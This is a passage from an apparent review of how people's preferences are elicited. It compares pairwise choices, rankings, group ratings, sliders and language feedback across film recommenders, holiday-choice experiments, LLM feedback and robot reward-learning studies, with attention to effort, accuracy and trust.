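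*Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) argues for pairwise queries because choosing the best of many answers becomes impractical as their number grows, while a pairwise query needs only one local decision. The argument is convincing for the paper's extreme case of 1,000 answers, which is too many for anyone to read, but it applies less clearly to a list of four. The supporting results measure how often the method found an answer that people would prefer, not how tiring the queries were.

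*Beyond Pairwise* (2025) argues, by contrast, that reducing a ranking to pairs can distort it and discard information. Its method trains language models directly on a single best answer or a ranked top few, and it reports consistent improvements. These improvements concern what a model can learn from a ranking once someone has provided it, not the effort of providing it. Katkuri and colleagues do compare how many requests the two formats need per round, with one for a single ranking and four for their pairwise method. However, a vision-language model answers those requests, so the counts don't account for human fatigue.

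None of these comparisons measures whether people find ranking language-model answers more demanding than choosing between two. Ouyang and colleagues surveyed their contractors, and the 19 who replied generally enjoyed the work, although some found it repetitive. But all of them had rated and ranked answers, so they could not compare the work with a pairwise version.

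## Choosing among groups of films: recommender studies

Unlike the contractors OpenAI paid to rank answers, newcomers to a film website are unpaid and can leave as soon as the questions become tedious. Yet the site needs their answers most, because a recommender has no data on a person who has not yet rated or chosen anything. Researchers call this the new-user problem, or user cold start. It is especially serious for collaborative filtering, which finds people with similar past ratings and recommends what they liked. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2025) notes that collaborative filtering generally works better than matching the features of films to a person's profile, but that it needs a history of the person's ratings.

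MovieLens, a film recommender run by the research lab GroupLens, used to require new users to rate 15 films. According to GroupLens, this usually meant paging through several screens and took over five minutes, and some people gave up before reaching the home page.

One remedy is to ask better questions about single films or pairs. Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and colleagues (2018) designed a fixed questionnaire that uses as few relative questions as possible to cover varied tastes. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation* reports that asking about two films at a time gives a recommender more information than asking about one. Another remedy is to let people judge many films at once, in groups that the system has already formed.

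### Points for groups of films

When GroupLens redesigned MovieLens, Chang, Harper and Terveen (2015), in *Using Groups of Items to Bootstrap New Users in Recommender Systems*, tried asking new users which groups of films matched their tastes. Clustering algorithms formed the groups, and the screen showed three typical films and three descriptive tags for each. On the live site, people assign points to the groups, as Fan, Ji and colleagues (2023) describe in *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens*. Someone might give several points to action films and none to documentaries.

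The system then converts points for groups into ratings for films, because its recommendation algorithms accept only ratings. It finds experienced users who prefer the same groups and gives the newcomer their typical ratings as a temporary profile. For example, if people who like a group of animated films give *Frozen* 4.5 stars on average and a war film 2.5, a newcomer who picks that group starts with both ratings.

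One answer can therefore fill in a whole profile, but the details come from other people. In GroupLens's example, rating "Disney animation" takes less effort than rating *Frozen*, *The Lion King* and *Bambi* separately. But a single group rating can't show that someone loves *Frozen* and can't bear *Bambi*. The experts who compared groups of robot behaviours could move a misplaced video to another group, whereas MovieLens gave users ready-made groups.

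Chang and colleagues tested the method in simulations and in an online experiment with users. People finished in less than half the time it took to rate 15 films and found the first list of recommendations more useful, but the system predicted their ratings slightly less accurately. GroupLens explains that points for groups do not show how generous a person is with stars, known as their rating bias.

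This is again the difference between relative and absolute answers. Suppose the system predicts 4.5, 4 and 3 stars for three films, and a new user who rates strictly gives them 3.5, 3 and 2. Every prediction is one star too high, but the order is correct. A list of recommendations depends mainly on the order, so people can be happier with a list even when its predicted ratings are less accurate.

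The saving in time is harder to attribute to groups. People can rate only films they know, and some of the five minutes probably went into paging past films they hadn't seen. Any method that sticks to familiar films would avoid some of that work. The number 15 was also a design choice, and in *Recommending for new users is surprisingly difficult*, GroupLens itself asked why people should enter 15 ratings and not ten or five. At a steady pace, seven ratings would have taken less than half as long as 15. Because the experiment compared judging groups with rating single films, it cannot show whether judging groups is quicker or more pleasant than answering pairwise or ranking queries.

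People who choose among groups still have to rate 15 films before they can use all of the site's features, according to Fan and colleagues. The points they give to groups only produce a first list of recommendations, mostly of well-known films. The group stage therefore gets people some recommendations sooner and leaves the slower rating questions for later. Its influence may last, because people mostly rate the films the site shows them. Among 2,544 users in the 2015 data, the first 15 ratings per person covered 2,240 different films and the next 15 covered 2,919, so the early ratings came from a narrower selection. Fan and colleagues argue that these early ratings largely determine how the system models a person's tastes.

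### Choosing between two sets

Loepp, Hussein and Ziegler (2014), in *Choice-Based Preference Elicitation for Collaborative Filtering Recommender Systems*, also asked about groups, but used questions closer to pairwise queries. People chose which of two sets of films they preferred, or said they didn't care. Five such choices were enough to produce recommendations.

The sets came from latent factors, which are hidden scales that an algorithm works out from a large table of people's ratings. It places every film on each scale so that the positions explain the known ratings as well as possible. One scale might roughly separate comedies from serious films and another reflect the amount of action, but nobody defines the scales in advance, and many have no obvious name.

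For each factor, Loepp and colleagues picked films in four steps:

1. They kept the 150 films with the most ratings and dropped those released before 1960, so that people would recognise most of them.
2. They removed the films with the most extreme values, because sets made from the very lowest and highest values had often been hard to tell apart in early trials.
3. They divided the remaining range into four equal intervals and took candidates from the lowest and the highest.
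4. Among these, they chose films close to average on all the other factors, so that the two sets differed mainly in one respect.

Suppose the remaining films run from −2 to 2 on the first factor. The low set then comes from the interval between −2 and −1, and the high set from the interval between 1 and 2. If a person chooses the high set, the system sets their position on that factor to 1.5, the middle of the interval. If they don't care, the system ignores the factor. After five choices, it recommends the six films closest to the person's position.

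The system uses these answers only to place the person towards one end of a scale. It does not derive pairs from them, so it avoids the false pairs that the robot tool could produce. The placement is coarse, though, because five questions with three possible replies each allow only 3⁵ = 243 sets of answers. If everyone sees the same sets of films, the system can distinguish at most 243 kinds of viewer.

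More questions would capture preferences in more detail, but early trials suggested that people could tell the sets of films apart well for only about five factors. Beyond that, films began to repeat and the differences became harder to understand. The algorithm finds the factors in order of how much variation in ratings they explain, so the first five are also the most useful.

People can compare sets of films without knowing every film shown, which is a practical advantage over comparing single films. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of knowing any given film, independently of the others. They will know both films in a pairwise query only 36% of the time. If each side shows four films, they will know at least one on each side about 95% of the time. Recognising one film may not be enough for a good judgement, but it gives the person some basis for choosing, and the posters and tags of the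 other films can suggest what kind of film the set represents.

### Effort, control and fit

Loepp and colleagues compared their method with three alternatives. The first displayed six popular films. In the second, people searched a film database until they found six they wanted to watch. In the third, they rated ten of the 30 most popular films, and a standard algorithm recommended six others. All 35 participants used all four methods in counterbalanced order and rated their agreement with eight statements on a seven-point scale.

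| Average agreement (1 to 7) | Popular films | Own search | Rating ten films | Choosing between sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The effort was acceptable | 6.89 | 3.49 | 5.17 | 6.20 |
| I was in control | 1.29 | 6.31 | 4.51 | 5.60 |
| The films fit my interests | 4.57 | 6.17 | 4.71 | 5.54 |
| I would use it with a rough idea of what I want | 2.54 | 5.31 | 3.63 | 4.14 |
| I would use it without such an idea | 4.91 | 3.34 | 5.14 | 5.94 |

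Searching gave people the most control but took the most effort, while the list of popular films required no effort and gave no control. Choosing between sets came second on both measures. This combination is unusual, because the format people preferred in the 2018 job search and the group tool for robots both seemed to offer more control but require more effort.

Choosing between sets did significantly better in 15 of the 24 comparisons (eight statements for each of three alternatives). Seven of these were against the list of popular films. People felt less in control of that list, as would be expected, since it was the same for everybody and took no input from them. Four more were against searching. The comparison with rating films matters most for the choice of query, and here the new method did significantly better on four of the eight statements: effort, control, trust and usefulness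 without a goal. Its lead over rating on fit was not significant (p = 0.08). In two comparisons it did significantly worse, as people found it more effort than the popular list and less useful than searching when they had a rough idea of what they wanted.

The effort result probably reflects the number of questions as well as their form, because five choices replaced ten ratings. Loepp and colleagues conclude that their method reduces cognitive load, but they asked only whether the effort was acceptable, and people may accept demanding questions if there are only five. They acknowledge that searching was also at a disadvantage, since someone looking for a film at home would normally stop after finding one.

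The study also cannot separate the effect of using sets from the effect of comparing, because the rating method asked people to rate single films, while the new method asked them to compare sets. A fifth method, in which people chose between two single films from opposite ends of each factor, would have shown whether using sets helped.

Two other studies, neither of which used ready-made groups, suggest that comparing may account for some of the benefit. *Can Trailers Help to Alleviate Popularity Bias in Choice-Based Preference Elicitation?* (Graus and Willemsen, 2016) describes both. In the first, an earlier study by Graus and Willemsen, people found that choosing a film from a list took less effort than rating films, and they felt more in control. In the second, by other researchers, people preferred a recommender that used pairwise queries to one that used ratings.

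### Familiar films

In their earlier study, Graus and Willemsen noticed that people who chose from lists tended to pick popular films, so the system recommended more popular films. People may choose what they remember, and they are more likely to remember a famous film. Choosing between groups could have the same drawback, because designers have to represent the groups with films that most people know. However, Loepp and colleagues' participants did not seem to be affected. They rated the novelty of their recommendations at 4.8 after choosing between groups and 4.9 after rating films, which was not a significant difference.

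Graus and Willemsen (2016) tried to reduce the bias by offering trailers. Participants chose one film from a varied list of ten, received a new list, and repeated this nine times before making a final choice from their recommendations. Of the 89 participants, 39 could watch trailers.

Participants who watched at least one trailer began to choose relatively less popular films after about five rounds. But offering trailers made no difference when the researchers compared everyone who had access to them with everyone who did not. Those who watched had chosen to, so they may have been more curious about unfamiliar films to begin with. Trailers did make the system seem more informative, but they also take time to watch, which reduces the time saving that made choice questions attractive.

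### Rating the Alps

Film groups are awkward to label because an algorithm forms them. Holidays can be grouped by properties that everyone can name. In the experiment with 27 holiday cards, "the Alps" covered nine holidays, one for each combination of accommodation and type of trip. By rating nine such properties, a person could indirectly express preferences about all 27 holidays.

Pommeranz, Broekens and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-angle view on preference elicitation for negotiation support systems*, the first report of that experiment, conclude that people seemed to like rating properties best. The participants, mostly students and researchers in information technology, also called it easy. These are the averages for four of the eight tasks, on seven-point scales:

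| Task | Effort | Liking |
|---|---|---|
| Rate properties on an ordinary scale | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| Rate whole holidays on an ordinary scale | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| Rate properties with the cartoon face | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Rate whole holidays with the cartoon face | 3.9 | 4.2 |

The difference in effort is clear, and the analysis found it significant. The evidence that people liked rating properties best is weak, because the liking scores are almost the same and the cartoon face scored slightly higher. A safer conclusion is that rating properties took the least effort of these four tasks and that people liked it about as much as the others.

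They also had a third way to explore whole holidays. Starting from a random card, they changed one property at a time until they reached their favourite holiday, then did the same to find the one they liked least. They rated the effort of this task at 3.0, compared with 2.0 for ordering properties three at a time, and found it less intuitive. Pommeranz and colleagues still describe it as the most popular of the whole-holiday tasks, and wonder whether this was because people enjoyed browsing or because they had fewer holidays to judge.

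The researchers could also use property ratings to reconstruct each person's order of the 27 cards about as well as with any other method they tried. They used a lexicographic rule, which puts every holiday with the top-rated property ahead of all those without it and uses lower-rated properties only to break ties. This can work for holidays because many of them share a property. It would fail for Ana's five job offers if salary came first, because the salaries are all different and working from home would never affect the order. The rule would give E, B, A, D, C, while her true order is A, B, C, E, D. It would get five of the ten pairs right, the same as the average from tossing a coin.

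For 11 of the 32 participants, the favourite and the least preferred holiday shared at least one property. One person's favourite was a relaxing holiday in an Alpine apartment, and their least preferred was a city trip with camping, also in the Alps. If this person liked the mountains for one kind of trip and disliked them for another, a single rating for the Alps could not express that. Pommeranz and colleagues take such cases as a sign that preferences for one property depended on the others. However, some of these people may have been indifferent to the shared property. Participants were also much less consistent about the bottom of their list than the top. The favourite they reached by browsing matched the top of their card order in 81% of cases, but the least preferred holiday matched the bottom in only 44%.

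A group formed by an algorithm can have the same problem. A person may like comedies with one actor and dislike that actor's thrillers, and a single score for a group containing both won't show this. A system could start with properties or groups and ask about single items later. *When and How to Ask* (2026) provides some support for this order. In a preliminary study of conversational recommenders, participants compared possible system replies, some asking about attributes and others about particular items. They mostly chose the attribute questions early on, but neither kind was enough for the whole conversation.

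### Four formats in one app

Unlike these studies, Fink (2025) compared a pairwise query with a query about several separate items, in *Choice-Based Preference Elicitation to Reduce the Cold Start Problem*, a diploma thesis at TU Wien about an app that recommends leisure activities. People saw pictures of activities and answered in one of four ways: swiping to say whether they liked one, giving it one to five stars, choosing the better of two, or picking the best and the worst of four. The system built a profile of their interests in six areas, such as sports and culture, from the answers, and people judged how well it fitted them. In all, 382 people completed the survey.

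Swiping was the easiest to use and had the highest completion rate, but it produced the least accurate profiles. Star ratings produced the most accurate profiles, but they took longer than swiping and fewer people finished. Pairwise choice was second in accuracy and reasonably quick, but it had the lowest completion rate. Picking the best and worst of four took significantly longer than any other method. More people finished it than finished the pairwise task, but its profiles were less accurate.

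That last result is surprising, because choosing the best and worst of four activities gives more information than answering a pairwise query. The best beats the other three and the worst also loses to the middle two, so one answer implies five of the six possible pairs instead of one. The profile may have made poor use of the extra pairs, or people may have chosen the worst of four less carefully than the best. Participants judged the accuracy of their own profiles, and Fink had no known utility function to compare the profiles with.

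Pairwise queries were the quickest to answer in the 2018 job search, but their low completion rate shows that quick queries don't guarantee that people will finish. People who left Fink's survey never rated its profiles, so a format that drives away impatient people may get better ratings from the patient ones who remain. The comparison is also limited because each participant tried only one of three pairs of methods. Four methods can form six pairs, so for half of the possible comparisons, nobody had used both methods.

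## How the options shown change the effort: robot studies

Ana can answer "A or D?" almost at once because her utilities for the two offers are 59 and 46. "A or B?" takes more thought because their utilities are only one point apart. Both are pairwise queries, so the difference in effort comes entirely from the options. With active query selection, the system decides which of these questions she gets. If a study compares pairwise queries with another format but also selects the options differently, we can't tell whether people reacted to the format or to the options. Robot researchers have tested the effect of the options separately by using only pairwise queries and changing only how the system picks the pairs.

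### Why a system may show two nearly identical options

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) describes a household robot that has to learn how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. The person's ideal speed could be anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second. The robot could ask "4.9 or 5.1 metres per second?" or "3 or 7 metres per second?" Either question would halve the range, because anyone whose ideal is below 5 should choose the slower motion and everyone else the faster one. But hardly anyone could see the difference between 4.9 and 5.1, while the difference between 3 and 7 is obvious.

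Volume removal, a popular selection rule at the time, does not favor the second query. The system starts with a weight for every possible set of preferences. After each answer, it multiplies each weight by the probability that someone with those preferences would have given that answer. The rule selects the query that should remove the most total weight.

Bıyık and colleagues recommend information gain instead, which they calculate as

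information gain = uncertainty about the answer − the person's own uncertainty.

The first term measures how hard it is for the system to predict the answer. The second measures how unsure the person would be when choosing, averaged over all the preferences they might have. A query scores well if the system cannot predict the answer but the person can give it confidently.

In an invented example, a person is equally likely to prefer slow or fast motions. Either kind of person picks the option that suits them 52% of the time when the speeds are 4.9 and 5.1, and 95% of the time when they are 3 and 7.

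| | 4.9 or 5.1 | 3 or 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight removed by an answer | 50% | 50% |
| Uncertainty about the answer | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The person's own uncertainty | 0.999 bits | 0.286 bits |
| Information gain | 0.001 bits | 0.714 bits |

If the person chooses 5.1, the weights of the two possibilities fall from 0.50 each to 0.26 and 0.24. The system has learned almost nothing, because the two possibilities are still about equally likely. If the person chooses 7, the weights fall to 0.475 and 0.025, so one possibility is now 19 times as likely as the other. The total weight falls by half in both cases, even though the system learns much more from the second.

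Bıyık and colleagues prove that volume removal gives two identical options its highest possible score. They argue that the rule works in practice only because the computer's search usually stops at another pair before finding this useless one. Information gain gives identical options the lowest possible score and takes about as much computing as volume removal.

A system can use the same calculation to decide when to stop asking questions. It subtracts a penalty for each query, reflecting the person's time for example, from the information gain, and stops once no query's gain exceeds its penalty. With a penalty of 0.1 bits, it would ask about 3 and 7 but not about 4.9 and 5.1. The designer still has to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth, and Bıyık and colleagues tested this stopping rule only on simulated users.

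### People found the information-gain queries easier

In the user study, 15 people judged the behaviour of a simulated car and a simulated robot that tosses objects into baskets, and 12 judged a real robot arm reaching for an object. In each task, they answered 30 pairwise queries in random order, 15 chosen by each rule, without knowing which rule had chosen each one. After each query, they rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose.

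People found the information-gain queries easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In both simulated tasks, volume removal produced significantly more pairs that people said they could not tell apart. Each person rated many queries, and if the researchers treated those ratings as independent, the p-value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. But the result was the same in every task, and the format and the screen did not change, so the pairs themselves are the likely cause.

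Active selection can make queries harder to answer than random selection does. In the study's simulations, simulated users gave more wrong answers to pairs chosen by volume removal than to random pairs, and slightly fewer to pairs chosen by information gain. If pairwise queries seem tiring in a study, the cause may therefore be a poor selection rule rather than the pairwise format.

### CRED and the choice of scene

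Information gain can only select from the options available. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, generate better options by also changing the scene in which the robot moves. For a delivery robot, their method works in four steps:

1. It samples many sets of preferences that fit the person's answers so far, and keeps those that differ most from one another.
2. For each set, it works out the route the robot would take if those were the person's true preferences.
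3. It calculates the information gain for every pair of routes and keeps the best pair.
4. It repeats this in altered versions of the scene, for example with gravel in place of grass, and shows the person the best pair it has found.

Each option in a query is therefore a route that a different person would consider ideal. If one person wants to avoid asphalt and another wants the shortest route, the method searches for a map on which the two would choose clearly different routes.

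The researchers compared CRED with two other ways of choosing pairs. One generated random paths in randomly altered scenes and picked pairs by information gain. The other took the system's current best guess about the person's preferences and added random variation to the resulting behaviour. Each of the 25 participants used all three methods in random order, both for the delivery task and for a task in which a robot carried coffee across a cluttered table.

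| Median rating | CRED | Random paths | Varied best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 1.83 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| Easy to choose (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

Tung and colleagues report that CRED did significantly better than both alternatives, except in one comparison of how accurately the system had learned. The size of the workload differences is hard to judge because the paper's text does not give the range of the workload scale. The ease ratings are clearer, and people disagreed most about the random paths, where the middle half of the ratings covered 3.75 points, compared with 1.75 for CRED.

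The random paths were the hardest to judge even though information gain had selected the pairs. Tung and colleagues note that these paths were difficult to interpret because they did not have to reach the destination. The information-gain formula rates a query as easy when one option is clearly better for the person, but it leaves out the effort of working out what each option involves. Two tangled routes that differ greatly in value can therefore be rated easy to compare even if comparing them takes a long time.

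The researchers told participants to keep the coffee away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt, rather than asking for their own preferences. In the formula for the correct answers, passing over electronics counted 20 times as much as passing over fruit. With instructions like these, a query is easy whenever only one path crosses a laptop. People using their own preferences to choose between a shorter route and a quieter one might find even well-chosen pairs difficult.

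### What this means for comparisons of formats

The choice of pairs may affect perceived effort as much as the choice of format. Ease ratings for CRED and random paths differed by 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, a quarter of its range. In Chen and colleagues' magazine study, effort ratings for full ranking and pairwise queries differed by half a point on a five-point scale, an eighth of its range. The comparison is rough because the questions, tasks and kinds of average differed, but it shows that choosing options differently for each format could easily hide a real difference between formats or create a false one.

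The study of group comparisons with ten experts has this problem, because only the group tool let the experts choose what to compare. They may have used that freedom to avoid hard ones.

The 2018 job search was a fairer comparison because the system used expected improvement to select new offers in every format. But the format still determined what people compared each new offer with. In a pairwise query, they always compared it with their current favourite. As the search went on, both offers were increasingly likely to be good, which would make the choice harder. Ranking also requires close decisions, because people have to place each new offer between its nearest neighbours, but they can quickly pass over the clearly worse offers. The study did not record how close the options were, so how much this affected the results is unknown.

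### "About equal" answers

Someone who sees no difference between two options has no right answer to an ordinary pairwise query. An "about equal" reply gives them one, and the system can learn from it that the two utilities are close. Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference a person notices:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(δ + r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the reward, the robot researchers' term for utility. The probabilities of choosing A and of choosing B now add up to less than 1, and the rest is the probability of "about equal". With δ set to 1, a person says "about equal" 46% of the time if the rewards are the same, but only 10% of the time if they are three points apart.

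In simulations, adding an "about equal" reply reduced wrong answers and made learning faster. Part of the benefit came from the information in these replies, because the system learned more slowly in three of the four tasks when it discarded them. Participants in the 2019 user study did not have this option, so that study does not show whether people find it easier.

### A slider carries more information but takes more effort

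In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021) let people show how much they prefer one of two videos by moving a slider between them. The middle means "about equal" and each end means a strong preference. This captures some of the information that a choice leaves out about how far apart the options are.

The largest utility gap among Ana's five offers is 13 points, between A and D. If she moves the slider all the way only for a gap that large, she would rate A over E at 5/13, or about 0.4, and A over B at about 0.1. Someone with the same tastes might move it all the way for a gap half that size, and would then answer 0.8 and 0.2. The system therefore has to estimate how far a person moves the slider for a given gap, along with their preferences.

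The study's slider had 21 positions, so an answer could carry up to 4.4 bits, compared with 1.6 bits for a choice among three replies. But people cannot place a slider that precisely. After pilot trials, the researchers assumed an error with a standard deviation of 0.35, or three and a half positions.

The researchers ran two online experiments in which people taught a robot how to serve a drink. Their preferences could concern the drink, the speed, the height of the movement and whether the robot carried the drink over a pan. Each person answered ten queries with each method. The first experiment had 18 participants and compared the two formats on randomly selected pairs. The second had 14 participants and used information gain for both. Participants rated the formats from 1 to 5.

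| | Choice with "about equal" | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| Ease, first experiment | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| Ease, second experiment | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Expressiveness, first experiment | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Expressiveness, second experiment | 4.3 | 4.3 |

In both experiments, people found the choice significantly easier than the slider (p < 0.01). They did not find the slider more expressive, although it let them say more. Perhaps they only wanted to say which video was better, or they weren't sure how 0.4 differed from 0.6. Pommeranz and colleagues had concluded that people accept extra work if it lets them express more, but people in these experiments noticed only the extra work.

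The system learned more from the slider. Wilde and colleagues used each person's data to predict ten further answers, and the predictions were significantly better after slider answers than after choices (p < 0.001). The ten answers were also given with the slider, which might have favoured it, but it still did better in a smaller test that mixed both kinds of answer. People's ratings of the robot's final behaviour did not differ significantly, so choices, the easier format, may be enough if the goal is only to find a good behaviour in a simple task.

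People rated the choice format almost equally easy whether the pairs were random (4.5) or chosen by information gain (4.6). Different people gave the two ratings, so this is not a proper test, but the ratings fit the idea that an "about equal" reply makes badly chosen pairs easier to answer. A study could test this by showing the same nearly identical pairs with and without that reply.

### When people disagree, rankings can reveal more

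A household robot may have to learn from several people rather than one, without knowing who gave which answer. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The top shelf has some space but usually holds cooked meals. The middle shelf is for fruit but is so full that something may fall off. The bottom shelf has plenty of room but usually holds only toys. People can reasonably disagree about the best shelf, and a system that assumes a single set of preferences may learn a compromise that suits nobody.

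Pairwise answers may not be enough to separate the groups, as an invented example shows. In one house, half the answers come from people who prefer top, then middle, then bottom, and half from people with the opposite order. In another house, half come from people who prefer middle, then top, then bottom, and half from people with the opposite order.

| Query | First house | Second house |
|---|---|---|
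| Top or middle? | 50% top | 50% top |
| Top or bottom? | 50% top | 50% top |
| Middle or bottom? | 50% middle | 50% middle |
| Shelf in second place in every ranking | Middle | Top |

No number of anonymous pairwise answers can distinguish these two houses from each other, or from a house where everyone answers at random. Rankings distinguish them immediately because each ranking records several judgements by the same person.

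This example assumes that people make no mistakes. For people who do, Myers and colleagues rely on a theorem about mixtures of Plackett-Luce ranking models, one for each group. The theorem guarantees that rankings of K options can separate M groups, except in special cases, if

M ≤ ⌊(K − 2) / 2⌋!

The brackets mean rounding down, and the exclamation mark is a factorial. With five options the formula gives 1, so it covers only one set of preferences. At least six options are needed to guarantee that the system can separate two groups. Eight are enough for six groups. The guarantee assumes an unlimited number of answers. Shorter rankings might sometimes work too, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

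The advantage comes from keeping each person's judgements together rather than from the ranking format itself. Myers and colleagues note that people could produce a ranking through several pairwise comparisons. If the system recorded that the same person had answered all three shelf questions on the same occasion, it could tell the houses apart. A system that splits rankings into pairs and pools them loses this advantage. In the first house, each shelf would again win half of its comparisons, even though everyone had ranked all three. This matters for language models too, since developers often pool pairs from many labellers.

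Another solution would be a separate model for each person, but Myers and colleagues point out that each model would then have less data, and that one person's preferences can change. For example, a usually timid driver may drive aggressively when in a hurry.

Participants in their user studies ranked six videos at a time, which is demanding because putting six options in a strict order takes at least ten yes-or-no answers. In one study, 24 people each completed 40 such rankings of a simulated lander, for a total of 240 videos each. In the other, 26 people worked in pairs and shared 40 rankings of a robot placing the banana. Choosing the videos by information gain reduced the number of rankings needed by about 35% for the lander and 10% for the robot, compared with random selection. This is a reason to use long rankings, but the researchers did not ask how much effort they took, so the studies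 don't show whether people would put up with them.

### Letting people say what should change

Even when a pair is well chosen, a robot cannot learn from someone's choice why they preferred that option. In *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*, Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) show people a single movement and ask them to type a change they want, such as "move farther from the stove".

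The system derives two kinds of pair from this sentence. In the first, the person prefers an imagined movement farther from the stove to the one they saw. In the second, they prefer that change to others they could have asked for, such as a faster movement, which the system infers from their choice to mention the stove. The second kind is less certain, since people may mention whatever they notice first.

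In the main comparison, ten people taught a real robot arm to pick up a spoon without hitting a pan. Each person gave 20 answers in each format, and five people started with each format. Afterwards, they said whether they were satisfied with several aspects of each format.

| Satisfied participants, out of 10 | Language | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient use of time | 9 | 1 |
| Convenient | 6 | 8 |
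| Adaptable | 8 | 3 |

People took 11.3% less time per query with language than with the pairwise format, even though they had to type. Hirota and colleagues explain that in the pairwise format people spent longer watching two movements and deciding between similar ones. Even so, two more people called the pairwise format convenient, though that difference could easily be chance. In the earlier study of an assistive robot, by contrast, feedback in people's own words was slower but less demanding than a questionnaire.

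The time saving also depends on how the pairs were chosen, and the researchers chose them at random. Choosing them by information gain might have avoided many of the similar movements that slowed people down, and could have reduced or reversed the 11.3% difference. The participants also had more practice with language feedback because they had used it in a previous experiment.

In a third experiment, Hirota and colleagues kept the language format and compared choosing movements at random with choosing them by information gain. Survey scores were 8.31% higher on average with information gain, but people's ratings of what the robot learned did not improve significantly. The robot had only 32 movements and each method used 20 queries, so the two methods must have shown many of the same movements. Selection may also matter less with language feedback, because people see one movement at a time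 and never have to choose between two that look alike.

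## Feeling understood and trusting the system

A well-chosen question can be easy to answer without showing the person what the system has learned. Suppose a system has already learned how much Ana values salary and days at home, but is still uncertain how much she minds each month of probation. It asks her to choose between offers C and E. Before probation is counted, C scores 57 and E scores 60, so her answer shows whether each of E's five extra months lowers its score by less than 0.6 points. But Ana has already chosen A over both, so the question looks pointless to her and she concludes that the system hasn't understood her. When it recommends A, she checks the other offers herself before accepting. She would still use the tool again because it set the offers side by side and took only two minutes.

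The system's model of Ana is accurate, but she doesn't feel understood or trust the recommendation, and she would still choose the tool again. Researchers have to measure accuracy, feeling understood, trust and willingness to use the tool again separately. They can test accuracy without live participants. *Pairwise and Attribute-Aware Decision Tree-Based Preference Elicitation for Cold-Start Recommendation*, for example, simulates people's answers from their past activity with music, but such a test can't show whether they would have felt understood.

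### A robot that had learned more than people thought

*Here's What I've Learned* (Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey, 2021) describes the same problem in a robot that puts away dishes. The robot has learned where to stack them but not how high to carry them. The pair of movements with the most information gain might be one that stays low and stacks the dishes and one that stays high and never reaches the stack. The person's answer reveals a lot about the height they prefer, but they will probably think the robot still hasn't learned where to stack the dishes.

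The researchers therefore added a second aim to information gain. They modelled what a person would infer about the robot from the last few questions. If the two options differ in some respect, the person would infer that the robot is probably unsure about that feature, and if they match, that it has probably learned it. The combined rule favours questions that are informative and lead the person to the right conclusion about what the robot has learned. For the dishes, both movements might end at the stack, but one would start high and the other would stay low throughout.

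In simulations, the robot learned as quickly with the combined rule as with information gain alone. It learned no faster from questions chosen only to show what it had learned than from random ones. Questions chosen only for information gain were no better than random ones at showing the simulated person what the robot had learned.

In a user study, ten people taught a robot arm three tasks with each rule, answering eight pairwise queries each time. Their ratings of the final behaviour did not differ significantly between the two rules (p = 0.233), but they found the combined rule's questions easier and more revealing (p < 0.01). The evidence is probably weaker than these p-values suggest, because each person gave several ratings. The study was also too small to establish that both rules learned equally well.

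A second study recorded both what ten new participants said and what they did. They taught the robot to stack dishes by answering up to twelve questions, and could let it work on its own after any of them. The robot had typically learned enough after two to four questions. With information gain alone, people never felt confident enough to stop, so they answered all twelve. With the combined rule, they stopped after about six. This is behavioural evidence of trust, although a mistake in the laboratory would have had little consequence for them.

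In another task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup the person wanted. With the combined rule, people recognised that the robot had learned the right shelf but not the right cup. With information gain alone, they were unsure about both. The combined rule therefore helped people see what they could and could not rely on the robot to do.

Both studies used only pairwise queries, so the differences came from the choice of pairs. A finding that people feel understood when answering pairwise queries may not hold if the pairs are chosen differently.

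The first study also shows that it is hard to ask people about improvement. Participants rated two statements: that the robot had learned from their answers and improved, and that it kept asking things it seemed to know already. People who agreed with the first should have disagreed with the second, but the answers were so inconsistent that the researchers did not analyse them. Perhaps some people saw the robot improve and still found its questions repetitive. The 2018 job search study asked about understanding and improvement in a single question, so it could not have detected such a conflict.

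### Showing people what their answers add up to

A system can also show people directly what it has learned, as Checco and Demartini did in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*. They asked 600 online workers to judge ten popular paintings in three ways: giving each one to five stars, giving each any positive whole number, and comparing all 45 possible pairs. The software built a ranking from each set of answers. In the pairwise version, a painting earned one point for every comparison it won. Participants then saw the three rankings in random order, without knowing which method had produced each, and judged how well each reflected their preferences.

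| | Stars | Any number | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the ranking (out of 5) | 3.89 | 3.74 | 4.30 |
| Times preferred to the other two | 107 | 98 | 243 |

The pairwise ranking won 54% of the 448 cases with a clear winner, compared with the one third expected by chance. Groups of 100 people used the methods in each of the six possible orders. People tended to favour the ranking from the method they had used last, but the pairwise ranking still came first in all six groups.

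Each pairwise query was quick, but answering 45 of them took clearly longer than giving ten ratings. Checco and Demartini estimate that the total time would be similar to that of the other methods if the system chose the pairs well.

The design also favoured the pairwise ranking in two ways. With only five star levels for ten paintings, some paintings had to receive the same rating. Each painting also appeared in nine pairwise queries but received only one star rating, so a careless answer affected the pairwise ranking less. The study therefore shows that 45 comparisons described people's tastes better than ten ratings did, but not that one comparison is better than one rating. Star ratings did better than pairwise choices in Fink's leisure app, but that app had to infer general interests rather than rank the same ten pictures.

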